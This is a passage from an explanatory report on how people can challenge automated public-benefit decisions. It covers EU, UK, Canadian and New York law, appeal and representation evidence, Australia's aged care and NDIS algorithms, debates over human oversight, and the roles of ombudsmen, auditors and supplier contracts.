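Not everyone needs every skill on the list. Every caseworker should be able to notice a suspicious date, but a small team could handle arguments about the meaning of "good reason". The office can also do less to maintain skills that last without practice, as the pilots' hand-eye skills did, and skills that staff could relearn before a backlog did serious harm.

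## Legal rights and outside help for people who challenge decisions

Even an office that keeps its staff in practice will miss some errors, and the person affected then has to object. Suppose the benefits office's software rejects a claim from the man who missed his assessment because he was in hospital, and a caseworker approves the rejection. He needs to know about the decision and the reasons for it, see the evidence, and reach a reviewer who can change the result, and he will probably need help.

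### One refused claim

The refusal letter gives him a month to ask for a review. If he is back in hospital when the letter arrives, he may miss the deadline. The letter needs to give a specific reason for the refusal, such as a lack of proof that he was in hospital, or he won't know what evidence to send.

But he has already sent the hospital letter, and the system's summary left it out. He can find this out only if he sees both his file and the summary. Otherwise he may send a second copy, which the system could miss too. The reviewer then has to open the file herself instead of relying on the summary. Even if she agrees with him, the rules may bind her to the software's result and prevent her from paying him.

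As a hypothetical example, suppose wrongly refused claimants face four obstacles (notice, reasons, evidence and review), and 80% of those who reach each one get past it. Only 41 in 100 would get their money (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect refusal letters would remove one obstacle and raise that to 51. An adviser who improved the odds to 90% at every stage would raise it to 66. This illustrates why one new right may achieve little if the other stages stay as they are.

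### What the law gives him

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A public agency may still make such decisions if a statute authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. Article 22 may not help a person who was refused if a caseworker signed the refusal, even if she spent only ten seconds on it.

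The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the rights of people who challenge automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to information.

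The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires an agency using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

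These provisions were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for this kind of system, including Articles 14 and 26, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so claimants may find it hard to use before the rules defining that category apply. The Act also does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, such as a simple income threshold.

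The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so they would probably cover a disability claim. These rules don't apply to a decision if a person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

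Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, and their duties increase with the impact. These duties include explaining decisions, telling people how to challenge them, and training staff to review and explain the system. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. The Directive is government policy, not a statute, so it gives a claimant no direct right to sue.

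New York's LOADinG Act was signed in December 2024. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed it and shifted its emphasis towards an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and disclosure of tools used in employment decisions. The Act also bars agencies from using AI systems to displace employees or take over their existing duties.

| Law | Protection for the affected person | Protection for staff skill | Protection for staff numbers |
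|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with safeguards | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Explanation of the decision | Overseers need competence and training | None |
| UK Act of 2025 | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and contestation | None, beyond requiring "meaningful" involvement | None |
| Canada's Directive | Explanation and a way to challenge | Training that increases with impact | None |
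| New York's Act | Little, mainly disclosure | Indirect, if staff keep their duties | Yes |

None of these laws requires an agency to test what its staff can do without the system. Training requirements come closest, but the accountants who lost their skill had also been trained. Laws that guarantee human review without setting staffing levels can also fail because reviewers run out of time. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on each case can handle about 3,000 a year, so if 10,000 people ask for a review, she can give each of them only 12 minutes. New York protects existing jobs, but an employee could keep hers and only approve drafts.

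### How many people appeal, and how many win

Appeals often succeed, but few people make them. The health policy organisation KFF found that private insurers running Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. In recent years, British tribunals have overturned roughly two-thirds of the decisions they heard on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

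These success rates are not error rates, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and because new evidence can change a decision that was reasonable when the official made it. The figures also mostly cover decisions in which people played a large part, so they can't show whether automated decisions are harder to challenge.

People who challenge decisions win more often when they have a representative. In *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989), Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30% to 48%. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that disability claimants with a representative won at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Both analyses controlled for other differences between cases, but representatives choose clients whose cases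 look promising, and the controls may not capture everything they notice.

A randomised trial found that offering legal representation had a much smaller effect. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak studied 207 people with unemployment benefit appeals who had asked a Harvard student clinic for help. The clinic offered to represent a random group of them. Of those who received an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed their cases.

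The trial tested the offer of help from one clinic, and many of the people the clinic turned away found a representative elsewhere. Everyone in the trial had also known to ask for help, unlike claimants who never ask. The judges in these appeals questioned witnesses themselves, so they may have done part of a lawyer's job. Representation probably matters more when nobody else at the hearing will look for the mistake. That could well be the case when the mistake is in a faulty summary, but nobody seems to have tested this on automated decisions.

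### Australia's aged care and disability assessments

Several reports claim that Australian officials and tribunals cannot alter an algorithm's result, and this is true of aged care assessors. Since November 2025, assessors have interviewed each older person who wants help at home and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no power to replace these results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

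Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that funding ranges from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year across eight levels, so an error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint in the Ombudsman's report about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a ten- to eleven-month wait despite serious needs.

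Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025 in which officials were still settling points about the override, about two weeks before the tool became mandatory. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently. This is a serious argument, because an override could favour people who happen to get a more generous assessor.

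The absence of an override is well established, but its effect on accuracy is not, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or count how many were wrong. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but the Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and the law.

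People can ask the department for a review, and by early June 2026 they had made 989 requests, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about ten times as many a month. If assessments continued at about the earlier rate, however, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. Liao lists these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finished:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
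|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

When reviewers reached a decision on the merits, they changed the result in 59% of cases (132 of 224). But more than half of all finished requests ended because the person withdrew or had no standing. Some may have withdrawn because they got a new assessment, while others may have given up. The figures also don't separate cases where reviewers replaced the algorithm's result from cases where they corrected the answers entered into it.

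Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill had not changed the law by the time the Ombudsman reported in October. A Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let clinicians override the algorithms during the assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government's response is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

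The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) plans to calculate each person's disability support budget by applying a fixed method to an assessment of their needs. According to Carevo's *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a guide by a care provider, the Administrative Review Tribunal will no longer be able to change the amount and can only send a case back for another assessment. Reports that tribunals will be powerless therefore go too far. The guide cites an agency official's briefing to staff.

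The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) describes a broader role. The tribunal will still take the place of the original decision-maker. It can examine whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the method correctly, and arrange a replacement assessment. But it has to use the same budget rules as the official. On this account, the tribunal could correct a mistake in the inputs or the calculation, but if the method gave A$40,000 to an accurately assessed person who needs A$50,000, it could not decide that the method itself produces too little.

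That would be a loss of discretion. NDIS's *a new way of planning* (2025) promises that trained staff will approve every plan, but they cannot depart from the method either. Carevo reports that people lodged 7,132 new tribunal appeals under the present system in the year to June 2025, and that the decision changed in 73% of cases. The government blames such disputes partly on inconsistent assessments, so a standard method might reduce appeals by improving decisions, or only by leaving people fewer grounds to challenge them.

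Nobody can check yet, because the algorithm was still only planned in September 2026 (Weisenberger, 2026, *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*). Another restriction already applies under a law passed in August, which lets only participants and their formal representatives ask for an early reassessment of a plan (NDIS, 2026). A doctor or support worker who sees that a plan is failing has to persuade one of them to ask.

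### Can a right to human oversight make things worse?

Restoring the assessors' override would satisfy many critics in Australia but might not satisfy Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override an algorithm's output, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

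Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, because they often fail to recognise bad advice and their overrides can introduce errors and prejudice. The policies then make a flawed system seem acceptable because a person is supposedly watching it, and they shift blame from the people who chose the system to the official who failed to correct it. The caseworker who approved the hospital refusal would be blamed, even though her manager gave her two minutes and the summary omitted the letter.

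He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Later evidence supports part of this criticism. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. But the child protection teams in Larimer County probably made better decisions with a score than without one, and Allegheny County's screeners did not blindly follow wrong scores. Effective oversight seems to depend on staff having information the system lacks and time to use it. These results don't undermine Green's demand for evidence, but they count against assuming that oversight will fail.

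Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what the person can do, but point out that correcting errors is only one possible job. A human can also keep a service running when the software fails, give reasons, treat someone with respect or slow a process down. They want the law to specify the person's job and give her what she needs to do it. A caseworker who rarely catches an error might still explain a refusal well, but that would be a poor defence for an agency that had promised claimants she would catch errors.

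The Australian tool also shows the problem with removing human discretion before anyone knows how well the algorithm works. An assessor who is sure that a result is wrong can currently only refer the case or ask for a review. By Green's standard, neither the government nor its critics have enough evidence, because no published study establishes whether assessors are usually right when they disagree with the algorithm. To find out, the department could have assessors record the level they would have chosen, then have independent clinicians judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the algorithm.

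### Advocates, ombudsmen and auditors

An advocate can see patterns that a single claimant cannot. If 30 people come to her with refusals involving the same hospital, she can tell the office that its software is losing letters. Demand for this help can grow quickly. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, whose advocates help people with aged care, reported that requests rose 50% over a three-month period after the new assessments began.

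Funding advocates for people who challenge the benefits office's decisions would be fairly cheap. If 2,000 refused claimants a year wanted help and each case took four hours, four full-time advisers could do the work. The money should not come from a budget the office controls, because the office could then cut its critics' funding. The advisers would also need access to the files and the system's summaries.

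Ombudsmen can demand documents and investigate a whole system without waiting for a claimant to sue. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined a system that monitors whether jobseekers meet the conditions for their benefits. According to its subtitle, the law had changed but the system had not. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 unlawful automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

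That investigation may have led to more staff. After a second report, the responsible department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government also announced A$44 million to fix the system, most of it for human decision-makers. This is a rare example of a challenge to automation leading to funding for human decision-making.

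An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to act. The health department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to let officials replace clinically inappropriate aged care decisions. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations made after Robodebt, one on explanations, review and open algorithms, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions. He doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. An agency that did not understand its own legal framework would have trouble using a well-argued complaint, and Social Mag reports that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

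Auditors can check whether an agency has enough competent people, which individual appeals almost never do. Canada's auditors counted how many employees each pay advisor could serve, which revealed a shortage that no single pay complaint would have exposed. But they reported after the pay system had failed. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from Australia's national audit office, lists the aged care system only as a potential audit. Before a system launches, auditors could require the agency to show that its reviewers can find planted errors and have time to look for them.

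### Contracts that keep the system open to challenge

All these outsiders need to know how the system reached its result, and a supplier's contract may prevent that. Idaho at first withheld its disability care formula as a trade secret. To avoid this problem, Canada's Directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems and to let outside parties examine them when necessary for an audit or court case.

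For the man with the hospital letter, a useful contract would let the office give him and his adviser the summary, the documents the system searched and the version of the software that processed his claim. It would also let an auditor run invented claims through that version to see whether the system overlooks other letters from the same hospital. These rights have to outlast the contract, since an appeal may continue after the office stops working with the supplier. The office should negotiate them before it buys, because it will have little bargaining power once it depends on the system.

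Publishing the rules can achieve some of this without a lawsuit. Australia's health department released information about its aged care funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. Reproducing results is a good test of openness because an adviser who can enter a client's answers and get the same funding level can change one answer at a time to find the one that made the difference.

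Good contract terms also need enforcing, so an agency that buys a right to inspect has to employ people who know what to look for. The Australian government awarded A$1.5 billion in contracts to the organisations that carry out aged care assessments. The department did not enforce its contracts' quality controls or check that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.
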